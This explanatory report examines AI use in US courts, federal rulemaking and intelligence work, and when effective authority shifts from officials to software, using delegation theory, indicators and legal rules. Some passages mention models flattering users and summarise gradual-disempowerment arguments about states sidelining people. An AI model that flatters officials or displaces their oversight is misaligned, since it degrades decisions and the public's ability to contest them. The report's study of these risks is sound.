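# Tracking the Adoption of AI in Courts, Rulemaking and Security Agencies

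## How AI enters judging, rule drafting and intelligence work

Courts, regulatory agencies and intelligence services in the United States now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to search, sort, summarise and draft the material on which officials base their decisions. Judges still sign judgments, agencies still issue rules under their own names, and intelligence services still take responsibility for their assessments. But officials in all three fields delegated much of the preparation to law clerks, contractors, junior lawyers and analysts long before AI arrived, so a signature never showed who had done the reasoning. With AI, software may have begun to decide matters that officials still sign off on. Judging whether it has starts with identifying where in each process software can do some of the work.

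### A court ruling

Before a judge rules, the parties file a complaint or a motion (a request that the court do something, such as dismiss the case), then briefs arguing each side, with exhibits attached. In a US federal court, much of this goes first to a law clerk, a lawyer who works for one judge. No statute defines a clerk's duties, but the Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020), a guide from the federal courts' education agency, lists the usual ones as doing legal research, writing memos, drafting orders and opinions, and checking citations.

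The clerk looks for binding precedents, reads them in full, checks that they still have authority and then writes a memo. A bench memo, which the judge uses at oral argument, sets out how the case arose, the facts, the issues, each side's arguments and the points on which to press the lawyers. Some judges also want a recommended result, and others forbid it. For a motion in a trial court, the memo commonly recommends a disposition, and some judges want a draft order to carry it out. The judge reads, perhaps talks the case over with the clerk, decides, writes the ruling or edits the clerk's draft, and signs.

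How much of this work judges do themselves varies widely. *Peek Behind the Curtain* reports that Judge Callahan of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, relies on four clerks to read the briefs, examine the record and prepare the bench memo. Most appellate judges regard doing all their own research and writing as a practice of the past, according to work by Gulati and Posner that Molloy cites in a law journal article.

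AI can now do some of the work at every step before a judge signs a decision. It can put filings in order and build a chronology from exhibits. In *Judges On AI*, Albright writes as a federal district judge in Texas about organising material this way for hearings and opinions. AI can also search case law and summarise briefs, and one product, Learned Hand, produces both research memos and draft orders. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that Los Angeles County's Superior Court began a pilot of Learned Hand in February 2026 and that a court in Riverside County is testing it too, mostly in civil cases so far. The company's chief executive, Shlomo Klapper, says court systems in ten states use it, including Michigan's Supreme Court, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). The tool checks every sentence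 of a draft order against the sources it cites. This check addresses hallucination, in which a language model presents false content as fact, such as a court case that does not exist.

An informal test from July 2025 gives some idea of how much of a case such systems can handle. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave the language model Claude Opus 4 the briefs and key precedents from a Supreme Court case he had argued, and had it answer the justices' actual questions. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, note that the model sometimes missed the point of a question, but Unikowsky concluded that a "robot lawyer" would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate. One case, judged by one of its own lawyers, is thin evidence of quality, but the model is also more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

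### A federal rule

Congress often leaves the details of a law to an agency, whose regulations then bind the public much as a statute does. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the default procedure, which comes from the Administrative Procedure Act. Agency staff develop a proposal and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, along with the legal authority for it. The public then typically has at least 30 days to comment. The agency must review the comments and may change the proposal. It publishes the final rule with its responses to the comments and a statement of the rule's basis and purpose. The rule generally takes effect at least 30 days later.

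Agencies send significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) for White House review before publishing the proposal and again before publishing the final version. OIRA examines the cost-benefit analysis and whether the rule fits the president's policy. After final publication, anyone the rule harms can usually sue, and a court may strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its authority, breached the Constitution or skipped a required procedure.

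*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) describes what language models can do in rulemaking. While developing a proposal, staff can use a model to review the policy and legal literature, generate arguments against the draft and write parts of the preamble, the long explanation that accompanies a rule. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations for repeal and drafts regulatory documents, and the Department of Transportation has reportedly planned to have Google's Gemini write proposed rules. After the comment period, a model can sort comments by subject, summarise them and pick out the significant arguments. It could also help draft the responses, and OIRA's reviewers could use one to compare a rule with its cost-benefit analysis. If the rule goes to court, the judge reads the preamble as the agency's reasoning, but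 a model may have written the first draft, and the judge's clerk may use a model to summarise it.

### An intelligence assessment

*AI and Expertise*, which Martin wrote under a pen name for the CIA's journal, describes all intelligence as delegation, in which policymakers rely on a service to observe and interpret events for them because they cannot sit in on another government's deliberations. The official account, *How the IC Works*, divides the work of the 18 US intelligence organisations into six steps. Policymakers set priorities. Agencies collect information from human sources, intercepted communications, satellites and public material. Staff process it, which includes decoding it, translating it and making it searchable. Analysts evaluate it and write finished assessments, which then go to policymakers, in some cases through the President's Daily Brief. Evaluation and feedback continue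 throughout.

Intelligence agencies collect far more than anyone can read, so somebody or something has to choose what an analyst sees. The CIA's OSIRIS platform does part of this for public material. It uses language models to summarise large volumes of material and gives analysts a chatbot for questions, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*. AI can also translate intercepts and flag changes in satellite images, and the gaps it finds can guide the next round of collection.

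The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires intelligence assessments to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumption and judgment, explain their uncertainty and consider alternative explanations. It also requires each service to run a programme that evaluates its products against these standards. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgments (an assessment's main conclusions), edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and flag trends, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. The same technology can shorten a finished assessment for a particular reader or answer follow-up questions about it.

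This is a big change in two years. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), from the policy institutes SCSP (American) and ASPI (Australian), described managers who banned generative AI or let their analysts use it only for narrow jobs such as summarising documents. Some proposals now go further than adding AI to the existing steps. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), also in the CIA's journal, proposes running collection, analysis and delivery at the same time. This could remove some of the handovers where a person now reviews the work.

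### Scores, text and agents

Three kinds of tool are used in these processes, and they leave different evidence. A predictive tool uses data about a person or case to produce a score, such as the likelihood that a defendant will miss a court date. Its influence is comparatively easy to study, because researchers can compare the scores with the decisions and count how often they agree.

A language model learns from an enormous body of human writing and generates text that is statistically likely to follow from the request. The process is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. The model may influence a decision through which precedent comes first in a memo or which objection a summary leaves out, and no single number can measure that influence.

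An agent is usually a language model with access to tools and a goal. It can run a search, open the documents, write a draft and check it without a new instruction at each step. The official may see only the finished product, while choices such as where to search and when to stop are recorded in the system's logs, if logs are kept. Ellis expects CIA officers to manage teams of agents within a decade. The categories overlap because an agent can call a predictive tool and a language model will produce a score if asked.

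### How preparation shapes a decision

This work determines what the decision maker sees, and in what light, though none of it is the decision itself. Georgetown Law's *The Bench Memorandum* (2018) notes that if a memo frames the issue as whether the trial court "incorrectly" did something, the reader can safely assume that the memo will find an error. Georgetown Law considers this proper, since the clerk is going to make a recommendation anyway. The Federal Judicial Center is more cautious. It tells clerks to supply arguments and precedents from all points of view, not to skew their research towards the result they favour, and not to let personal opinion shade the statement of facts. Los Angeles County's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, similarly worries that a tentative ruling (a provisional decision) written by AI could subtly sway the judge, KFI AM 640 reported.

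Sorting can matter even more than wording, because an omission is hard to notice. Suppose a model summarises several thousand comments on a proposed rule and drops one serious objection. The agency will not answer that objection, and a court may strike down the rule as a result. Ascher argues that agencies should not use a model where checking its answer takes about as much work as doing the research from scratch. By Ascher's account, an agency lawyer can check a claim that a rule fits one named case by reading the case, but checking a claim that it fits all relevant precedent takes about as much work as the original research. Checking a comment summary for omissions may likewise take about as much work as reading the comments. Agencies could test the summaries on past rulemakings, or against a sample of comments that staff have independently judged significant.

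A single word can determine what an intelligence assessment concludes. On the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's scale, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 percent. An analyst who leaves a model's "likely" in place gives the reader that estimate, even if the analyst never worked one out. Many people also discover what they think by drafting. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University quoted by Ascher, says that "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking."

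The same could be said of clerks and junior staff. Ascher largely agrees, and recommends that agencies supervise models much as they supervise junior employees. But a model has no professional accountability and can produce more text than its supervisors have time to read. Its fluent, confident prose also encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. One clerk's slant affects one judge's cases, while a slant in a product that courts in ten states use could affect all of those courts in the same direction. Models can also reinforce an official's own views. They tend to tell users what they want to hear, so an official who asks a leading question may get what looks like independent support for a personal preference that has not been tested.

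### Adoption and reliance

Adoption means that officials use an AI system for some part of their work, whether or not it affects decisions. Reliance means that an official acts on AI output without having reached the same result independently.

A court has adopted Learned Hand if its judges have the tool write research memos. A judge relies on it when she denies a motion based on the memo's account of the precedents without having worked through them herself. A judge who reads the briefs and concludes that the motion fails before opening the memo is not relying on it, even if the memo agrees. In an agency, staff who run public comments through a sorting tool have adopted it, and they rely on it once they answer the objections in its summary without looking for others. An intelligence analyst who puts questions to the OSIRIS chatbot is part of its adoption, and relies on it when repeating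 its summary of foreign news reports in an assessment without opening the reports.

Reliance can be sensible, as it is with a good clerk. An official can also rely on software for many details without transferring effective authority, meaning actual control over the decision. Reliance is harder to establish than adoption, which contracts and user accounts can show, because it depends on what the official had worked out before reading the output. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI*, based on interviews with 13 American judges in late 2025, found that all of them agreed judges must remain "the deciders". Either judge in the Learned Hand example could sincerely agree, so such statements don't establish whether a judge relies on the software.

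### Why use is hard to observe

Court deliberation is confidential. Clerks must keep all case-related matters confidential, which the Federal Judicial Center says includes a judge's instructions and discussions of a case. The parties see the ruling but normally don't see the internal memo or draft that preceded it. CalMatters reported that litigants in the California pilots may not know whether the tool was used on their case.

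Agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings, Dooling argues in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). They can also often withhold drafts and internal advice from before a decision under a legal privilege. This makes improper AI use hard to challenge, because opponents need to know which rules AI helped write, and AI text can pass undetected. Courts make discovery harder by presuming that officials have done their duties properly. Dooling concedes that the public never knew which staff members wrote a given rule, but that mattered less while people could reasonably assume that the agency controlled the writing.

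Intelligence work is also subject to classification, which can cover the sources, the finished assessment and the software. Congressional committees and inspectors general have access that the public lacks, but they cannot freely publish what they learn. Ellis's speech, which Defense One called "a rare public glimpse" of the CIA's use of AI, was an account by the agency's own leadership.

The last obstacle is that generative AI is now built into common word processors, email programs, and Westlaw and LexisNexis, the legal databases that clerks have used for decades. A clerk can read a machine-written summary above a list of search results without choosing to use AI. The judiciary's own effort to write rules for AI has bogged down, partly over how to define the term, and officials are moving towards shelving the effort, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys,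 Judges Protest*. Two clerks who ran the same search could therefore honestly give opposite answers to a survey about AI use.

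## What a shift of authority would be and what would reveal it

Even a complete record of which officials used AI, and for what, would not show who controlled their decisions, because an official can hold the power to decide and still leave the real choice to somebody else. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how this happens in human organisations. It separates formal authority, the right to decide, from "real authority", effective control over decisions. In this account, a superior can always overrule her subordinate. But if he knows much more than she does and their aims are reasonably close, she rubber-stamps his proposal, because choosing without the facts could turn out worse. He then has real authority, although she keeps all the formal authority.

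In this account, rubber-stamping is the superior's best option given what she knows, so authority could shift to AI even if officials are diligent and honest and the software does not seek power.

### A rubber stamp in numbers

In the model, the subordinate learns which options are good with probability e and recommends the one he likes best. The superior can investigate too. She learns the answer with probability E, and a higher E costs her more effort. If she learns it, she picks the option that suits her best, worth B. If she doesn't, she approves his recommendation, which on average gives her only a fraction α of B because his aims differ from hers. Her expected payoff is:

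E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − cost of investigating

She does best by investigating until the cost of a little more effort reaches (1 − αe) × B. She therefore investigates less when less is at stake, when the subordinate is informed more often, or when his aims are closer to hers.

Now suppose the subordinate is an AI system, and an agency official has to choose among several ways of amending a rule. The right choice is worth 100 to her and a wrong recommendation is worth nothing, but some of the options she might pick without information would do real damage. Investigating with probability E reduces her payoff by 50 × E². Her adviser always has a recommendation, so e is 1, and α is the share of recommendations that she would have chosen herself with full information. With these numbers, her best E is 1 − α. The table compares a junior lawyer whose recommendations are right 60% of the time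 with an AI system whose recommendations are right 90% of the time.

| | Junior lawyer | AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right recommendations | 60% | 90% |
| Cases she investigates | 40% | 10% |
| Cases she approves without knowing the answer | 60% | 90% |
| Recommendations she overrules | 16% | 1% |
| Wrong recommendations that go through | 24% | 9% |
| Her payoff after the cost of investigating | 68 | 90.5 |

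The official is better off with the AI because she makes fewer mistakes and does less work. But she controls far fewer of her decisions, and she catches only one in ten of the AI's errors, compared with four in ten of the lawyer's. Her override rate falls from 16% to 1%. If she had kept investigating 40% of cases, she would have overruled the AI in 4% of all cases, so the fall from 16% to 4% comes from better advice. The rest comes from checking less. Someone who saw only the override rate could not tell how much of the fall came from each cause.

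The example assumes she knows how good the AI is. Suppose she believes it is right 90% of the time, but the true figure is 70%. She still investigates only 10% of cases, and 27% of her decisions are now wrong. That is worse than with the junior lawyer, even though the AI gives better advice than the lawyer did.

Workload has a similar effect. If she handles two such decisions with the same capacity for work, she investigates only 5% of the AI's recommendations on each. Aghion and Tirole also find that the more urgent a decision is, the more likely the superior is to rubber-stamp it. Courts with backlogs and intelligence services in crises face both conditions.

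Not all of the theory applies to software. A human subordinate works harder when he expects his proposals to survive, which gives a superior a reason to intervene less, but a language model has no obvious equivalent of that motivation. It also has no career to advance, though its recommendations can still depart from what the official wants because of errors, bad data or the way a company trained it. Aghion and Tirole also describe a variant in which the superior can protect herself. One option would harm her, so she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows her evidence that rules it out. An official could make the same demand before signing an AI's draft.

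### From one office to the whole state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need their cooperation. Elections are the visible check on governments, but governments also depend on people to pay taxes, staff the administration, serve in the army and comply with the law without constant coercion. If AI takes over that work, governments lose a reason to look after the people who used to do it.

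The argument covers taxes, security and law. A government that draws most of its revenue from AI companies has less need of educated, productive citizens. A security service staffed by machines has no people who might refuse an order. If AI drafts and interprets the law, the law could become too complex for people to use without AI help. States would adopt these systems anyway, because rival states do, because the systems make administration cheaper, and because software does not build a power base. In the milder outcome, termed relative disempowerment, elections continue and services may even improve, but politicians turn to AI to learn which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. In the severe outcome, the state pursues its own survival and treats human involvement as a source of error.

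The opening premise has some historical support. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens. But Norway has large oil revenues and a stable democracy, so strong institutions can survive when a state depends less on taxpayers. The tax argument also holds only if AI comes to produce a large part of the economy's output. Kulveit and colleagues' own figures show that labour's share of US output has stayed near 60% for over a century, and observing courts and agencies can't show whether that will change.

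The argument about refusal applies more directly to intelligence work. An analyst can refuse to slant an assessment or can report misconduct to an inspector general, and an agency that replaces analysts with software has fewer people who might do so. But human staff have also carried out many abuses, and a model can refuse requests, though on terms its developer sets. The part of the argument about competitive pressure is weaker for judges. Intelligence services have foreign rivals, but a court doesn't lose its cases to a competitor because its judges insist on reading the briefs.

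The claim that the loss would be effectively irreversible is the least supported. Kulveit and colleagues offer mechanisms and historical parallels, and they propose ways to measure human influence but report no measurements. One proposed metric is the complexity of legislation, which is a poor guide on its own because statutes were growing longer well before AI. They also suggest tracking AI's role in legal processes, policy formation and security agencies, which is more promising.

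### Reports, routes and drafts

China's emperors kept the final say but could not read all the paperwork. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses episodes from three dynasties to show how the people between the emperor and the paperwork gained control.

Niu matches three episodes from imperial China to features of AI systems. Under the Qin, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. He later had the officials who said it was a deer prosecuted, and officials learned not to report what they saw. Niu compares this to models' tendency to flatter their users. Under the Tang, eunuchs who began as messengers came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, which Niu compares to search tools that pass on only the top-ranked documents. Under the Ming, grand secretaries attached a proposed reply to each document, and the emperor, who could not answer them all, generally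 approved what they had written. Niu compares these replies to fluent AI drafts that take less effort to sign than to redo.

The reporting parallel is the weakest, because Zhao Gao's courtiers deferred to the chancellor, whereas a flattering model produces answers that agree with the person using it. Flattery can leave an official badly informed, but she still decides based on her own opinion, so it harms the quality of her decisions more than it shifts authority away from her.

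Routing is a better fit, since a judge cannot weigh a precedent that never reaches her. Clerks have always left things out and legal databases have long ranked their results, so AI extends an old problem. It may even make the problem easier to inspect. Niu proposes that systems record which documents they retrieved and then excluded, and why, which few clerks could do. A reviewer could then see whether a system regularly drops one kind of precedent.

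The drafting argument is plausible too, but a high approval rate does not prove it. Aghion and Tirole warn that counts of overrulings must allow for self-censorship, because subordinates don't propose what they expect to be refused. The Ming secretaries may have written what they knew the emperor would accept, in which case their success would reflect his authority. To find out, a historian would need to know what happened when they proposed something he disliked.

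Niu adds a statistical test covering ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. If digital administration hides failures, countries that improve their online public services should see fewer AI incidents reach the public record. Niu finds weak evidence that they do. A rise of 0.1 on the United Nations' online services index, which runs from 0 to 1, is associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance that a country has any recorded AI incident the following year. The estimate rests on 80 observations and is significant only at the 10% level. A stricter version is significant at the 5% level but uses only six of the countries, and the index shows no clear relation to the number of incidents per person. The test does not measure government use of AI or who makes the decisions.

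Niu concedes that the data cannot distinguish an administration that causes no harm from one whose harm goes unreported. In two well-known failures, harm built up for a long time before it became a public issue: Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts automatically, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a risk-scoring system helped to single out families as suspected frauds. They show that an optimistic reading of a clean record can be wrong, but two well-known cases are weak evidence of how often it is.

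### Is this different from relying on clerks?

One objection is that officials have always signed other people's work and can take back what they delegate. A judge can dismiss a clerk, and a minister can reorganise a department. Democracies hand whole fields of policy to central banks and regulators. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) accepts that such delegation is routine, and argues that it works because those who delegate can monitor the delegate, judge its performance and withdraw the power. On that view, what matters is whether officials can still do those things when the delegate is an AI system.

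In some ways, agencies can oversee AI better than they can oversee staff. An agency can give a model the same file twice with one fact changed and compare the answers, whereas a clerk would remember the first version. Software can log every document it opens. Cancelling a contract may also be easier than replacing a team of civil servants, provided someone can still do the work.

Delegating to an AI agent differs from delegating to a person in other ways. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that delegation between people relies on training, shared professional habits and conversation. A manager can ask whether a subordinate understands why something matters, and correct him if he doesn't. With an AI agent, the organisation has to spell out those reasons in advance, in a form it can check later. A model will also answer the manager's question, but a fluent answer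 is weak evidence of how it will act on the next case.

A clerk also answers to one judge, whereas an AI product's behaviour is partly controlled by the company that trained it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses "stacked delegation" to describe an organisation delegating to a system whose limits a vendor has already fixed. Park gave models 20 scenarios with two options each and varied the context to see whether their recommendations would change. Meta's Llama became much less likely to change its recommendation after alignment training, in which a developer tunes a model towards chosen values, even when the context gave a legitimate reason. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so. The scenarios concerned business management. Some rigidity is also desirable, because a model should not drop its safety concerns under pressure. But an agency that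 finds a model's priorities wrong for its task may be unable to change them by rewording its instructions. A government that trains and runs its own model would largely avoid this problem.

Volume is another difference. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) leaves open the question of how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. The numerical example suggests what happens when there are too many.

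*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) uses principal-agent theory, the study of delegation to someone who knows more than you do, to sort these concerns into three problems. Assessability is whether officials can understand how the system reaches its results. Dependency is whether they could still take the task back after human expertise has declined. Contestability is whether anyone can effectively challenge a decision. Wuttke and his colleagues expect "failure by success", in which early efficiency gains encourage wider use and the problems appear only later.

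To see how the public might react, they ran a survey experiment in the United Kingdom with 1,198 participants in the final analysis. Each participant read three short scenarios, on tax, welfare and bail. Each scenario described human officials doing the work, a fast and cheap AI system doing it, or the same AI system with one of the three problems added. Participants then rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control on seven-point scales.

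Participants' trust was higher in the AI scenario with no added problems than in the scenario with human officials (3.71 versus 3.21), but their sense of lost control was also higher, by 0.36 points. When any of the problems was added, trust fell below its level in the human scenario. The sense of lost control rose to between 5.36 and 5.43, compared with 4.14 in the human scenario, and about two thirds of participants wanted the state to use less AI.

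These are large effects, but much of their size came from the wording of the scenarios. In the contestability scenario on tax, participants read that the human had become "a mere rubber stamp" in a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". No scenario described human officials failing as badly, so the experiment cannot show whether people object to AI in particular or to any bureaucracy that nobody can challenge. It also measured feelings about control in imaginary systems, not whether officials have lost control of real ones, which citizens are badly placed to judge.

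### Nine indicators

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a human reviewer's approval offers real protection only if the reviewer has adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) adds that the reviewer must be able to see objections and ask for further checks, and notes that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. The nine indicators of a shift of authority listed below are mostly signs that one of these conditions is missing, and each can give a false alarm.

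1. The AI's output takes legal effect with no human act. This is the clearest case, because formal authority has moved along with effective authority. It is a false alarm if the software only applies a fixed rule that people wrote, as when a filing system rejects a form with no signature.

2. Officials must justify departing from the AI but not following it. Agreement then costs nothing and disagreement costs time and exposure. Yet written reasons are also how an institution finds out where its system goes wrong, and they can protect equal treatment. US federal judges must give specific reasons for sentencing outside guidelines that a human commission wrote. Niu suggests one remedy for the imbalance, which is to make officials record a reason for approving as well.

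3. The override rate is low or falling. In the numerical example it fell to 1% partly because the advice had improved. A low rate can also mean that developers built the system to predict what these officials would decide anyway, or that a supervisor deliberately steps in only on important matters.

4. Counterfactual influence is high, meaning that officials would decide differently if the AI had advised the opposite. The false alarm here is an AI that supplies a fact the official could not otherwise have. If a system translates an intercepted message and the translation is reversed, the analyst's conclusion will change, just as it would with a human translator.

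5. Review time is too short to read the material. A 12,000-word memo takes about 50 minutes at 240 words a minute, so approval after three minutes suggests that nobody read it. But the official may have read the case file the day before or worked from a printed copy, and logs usually record only how long a document was open on a screen.

6. The AI sets the options or writes the first draft. Whoever does this decides what the official has to argue against. It means much less if she had already made up her mind and told the system what to write, as judges often do with clerks.

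7. The office can no longer work without the system. An outage tests this well, and so would a planned week without the software. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that lost human expertise eventually makes delegation irreversible, though on the strength of a simulation set around 2049. Dependence alone is not enough, since a court that stops when its electronic filing system fails has not let the filing system decide its cases.

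8. AI also does the checking. Two models, or one model used twice, can share a blind spot, and the official then sees an error with a seal of approval on it. A check against an independent source is much less worrying. A program that looks up whether a cited case exists in a legal database can be more reliable than a tired clerk.

9. Affected people cannot see or contest the AI's part in the decision. Here the false alarm is secrecy that has nothing to do with AI, such as the confidentiality of bench memos. An appeal that considers the whole case afresh can also correct an AI's mistake without anyone learning that there was one.

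Some indicators are stronger evidence of a shift of authority than others. A first draft written by AI is now too common to show much by itself. The evidence is stronger when another AI system checks the draft and an official then approves it in three minutes.

### Agreement is not influence

Counterfactual influence comes closest to measuring effective authority directly. For a decision with two possible outcomes, such as granting or refusing a request, it is:

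P(decision | AI advises it) − P(decision | AI advises against it), in comparable cases

P is probability and the vertical bar means "given that". A result of 0 means the advice makes no difference to how often officials reach that decision, and a result of 1 means they always follow it.

Suppose two offices decide applications for exemptions from a rule, and both agree with their AI system 95% of the time. Of 100 applications that the AI advises granting, each office grants 95. Comparable officials in each office then get the same applications, but with the AI advising refusal. In the first office they grant 93, so the AI's counterfactual influence there is 0.95 − 0.93, or 2 percentage points. Officials in that office were reading the applications and reaching much the same answer as the AI. In the second office they grant only 5, so the influence is 0.95 − 0.05, or 90 points. Officials there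 follow the advice 95% of the time whether it is to grant or refuse, and what the applications say hardly matters.

The two offices can't be told apart from ordinary records, because both have an override rate of 5%. Comparing how often each office grants applications when the AI advises for or against doesn't help either. Suppose half of the applications are strong and half are weak, and the AI advises granting the strong ones and refusing the weak ones. Officials in the first office, judging almost entirely for themselves, might grant 95% of the strong applications and 5% of the weak ones. That gap of 90 points is the same as in the second office, but nearly all of it comes from differences between the applications. To measure the effect of the advice, researchers need cases that differ only in the advice. An agency should not deliberately use wrong advice on real applications, so researchers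 usually work with mock or past cases, or compare real cases that fall just on either side of a cutoff.

The formula measures only the net change, so if four decisions move towards the advice and two move away from it, the result is two even though six decisions changed. It also requires advice that someone can reverse, and a memo that frames the question badly or leaves out a precedent has no simple opposite. Researchers can instead give officials two versions of the memo and compare their rulings. Influence can also grow. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models reliance as something that changes over time and that the adviser can affect, so an estimate from an office's first month with a system may be too low by its second year.

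## Laws and court rules on whether a person must decide

Formal authority is easier to track than influence because legislatures and courts write it down. A statute that lets a computer issue decisions is public and takes effect on a known date. But a legal text cannot show whether officials who keep the power to decide still use it.

Most of the rules on AI in government leave the decision with a person. Depending on the rule, that person may have to sign the decision, review the output, give reasons, or tell the parties that software was involved, but few rules provide for anyone to check whether they do.

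### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

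The word "solely" matters most, because the article would restrict hardly anyone if a glance at a screen counted as human involvement. European data protection authorities therefore said in 2018 guidance that the involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Courts have applied similar tests. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts as automated because Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score produced by SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was itself an automated decision if a bank drew "strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The court reasoned that Article 22 would otherwise be easy to circumvent.

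The SCHUFA ruling comes close to a legal test of effective authority. But the case depended on an applicant who knew that a score existed, and litigants rarely know what a judge read in chambers. Data protection authorities also have no power to supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover rule drafting, because a general regulation is not a decision about one person. The GDPR doesn't cover national security at all.

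In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes a compromise text, as of April, that would keep the prohibition but loosen the contract exception by letting automation count as "necessary" even where a person could have made the decision. That change matters more to banks than to courts and agencies, which mostly decide under statutes. No change is law yet. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

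### The EU AI Act in court

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems rather than judicial decisions. Its high-risk category includes AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. Providers must design such a system so that a person can understand its output, disregard that output and stop the system. A court that uses one must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do those things, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months.

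The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives tools that draft judgments, or that read the facts and select the precedents, as examples of high-risk AI. A keyword search of a case law database is not high-risk. Software that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions left open is exempt, because the judge has already done the work. Judging by these examples, Learned Hand's research memos and draft orders would be high-risk in Europe. The Commission also assesses each product as a whole, so a vendor cannot avoid the high-risk category by splitting a product into modules that look harmless individually.

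The Commission gives one doubtful example when it excludes tools that build a chronology from the evidence. It reasons that these tools organise material without evaluating it, but a chronology can mislead a judge just by omitting an event.

The EU AI Act does not forbid a judge to sign whatever an AI system drafts. Recital 61 says "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity", but a recital only helps courts interpret a law and is not binding by itself. The Act provides even less guidance for administrative agencies. *The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law* points out that the Act does not directly address what legal basis an automated administrative decision needs, or how people should review such decisions before they reach a court.

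The high-risk duties do not apply yet either. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities and already in use by then have until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly in the meantime. Even once the duties apply, the authorities that enforce the Act may not interfere with judges' work on cases.

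### Rules written for judges

Colombia's Constitutional Court had to decide what counts as replacing a judge. In 2023 a judge in Cartagena questioned ChatGPT and quoted its answers in a ruling on whether an autistic child's family had to pay fees for his treatment. In ruling T-323 of 2024, the court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached and justified his decision before he consulted the chatbot. This distinction is nearly the same as the one between adoption and reliance, and it seems the right one.

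It is hard to prove whether a judge reached a decision before consulting AI. The Constitutional Court had unusually good evidence because the judge had disclosed the ChatGPT exchange in the ruling. But a judge who asked ChatGPT first and found the reasons afterwards could have written the same text. The court also told the judiciary's governing council to write guidelines, which followed in December 2024. They keep judges responsible for their decisions and call for them to check AI output and be open about using it.

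In Brazil, Resolution 615/2025 of the National Justice Council, which oversees the country's courts, prohibits generative AI from deciding cases without the judge's guidance, verification and review. The judge may choose whether to mention AI in the ruling, but if generative AI helped to write it, the court's internal system must record that automatically for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. This is the most useful provision in any of these texts for measuring use, because it depends less on what judges disclose. However, a court's system cannot log the use of a chatbot on a judge's own phone. Brazil's rules on drafting are less strict than the EU's. They class tools that write supporting text for rulings as low-risk, as long as the judge gives the instructions and settles the final version.

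The firmest wording comes from China's Supreme People's Court, whose 2022 opinion on AI says that AI may never decide in a judge's place, however far the technology advances. AI output is for reference only, and judges may decline to use AI or stop using it at any time. Yet the same opinion promotes software that warns when a ruling deviates from those in similar cases. If court managers ask judges to explain each warning, judges would have to justify rulings that depart from the usual outcome but not rulings that follow it.

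The US federal judiciary has only recommendations on AI use. Its Administrative Office issued interim guidance in July 2025, which its director, Robert Conrad, described in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that October. The guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It recommends that users independently verify all AI output, states that they are accountable for the work, and suggests that they consider whether to disclose AI use. It encourages courts to write their own local policies and does not give the parties a right to know whether AI was used.

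### Lawyers must disclose, judges mostly need not

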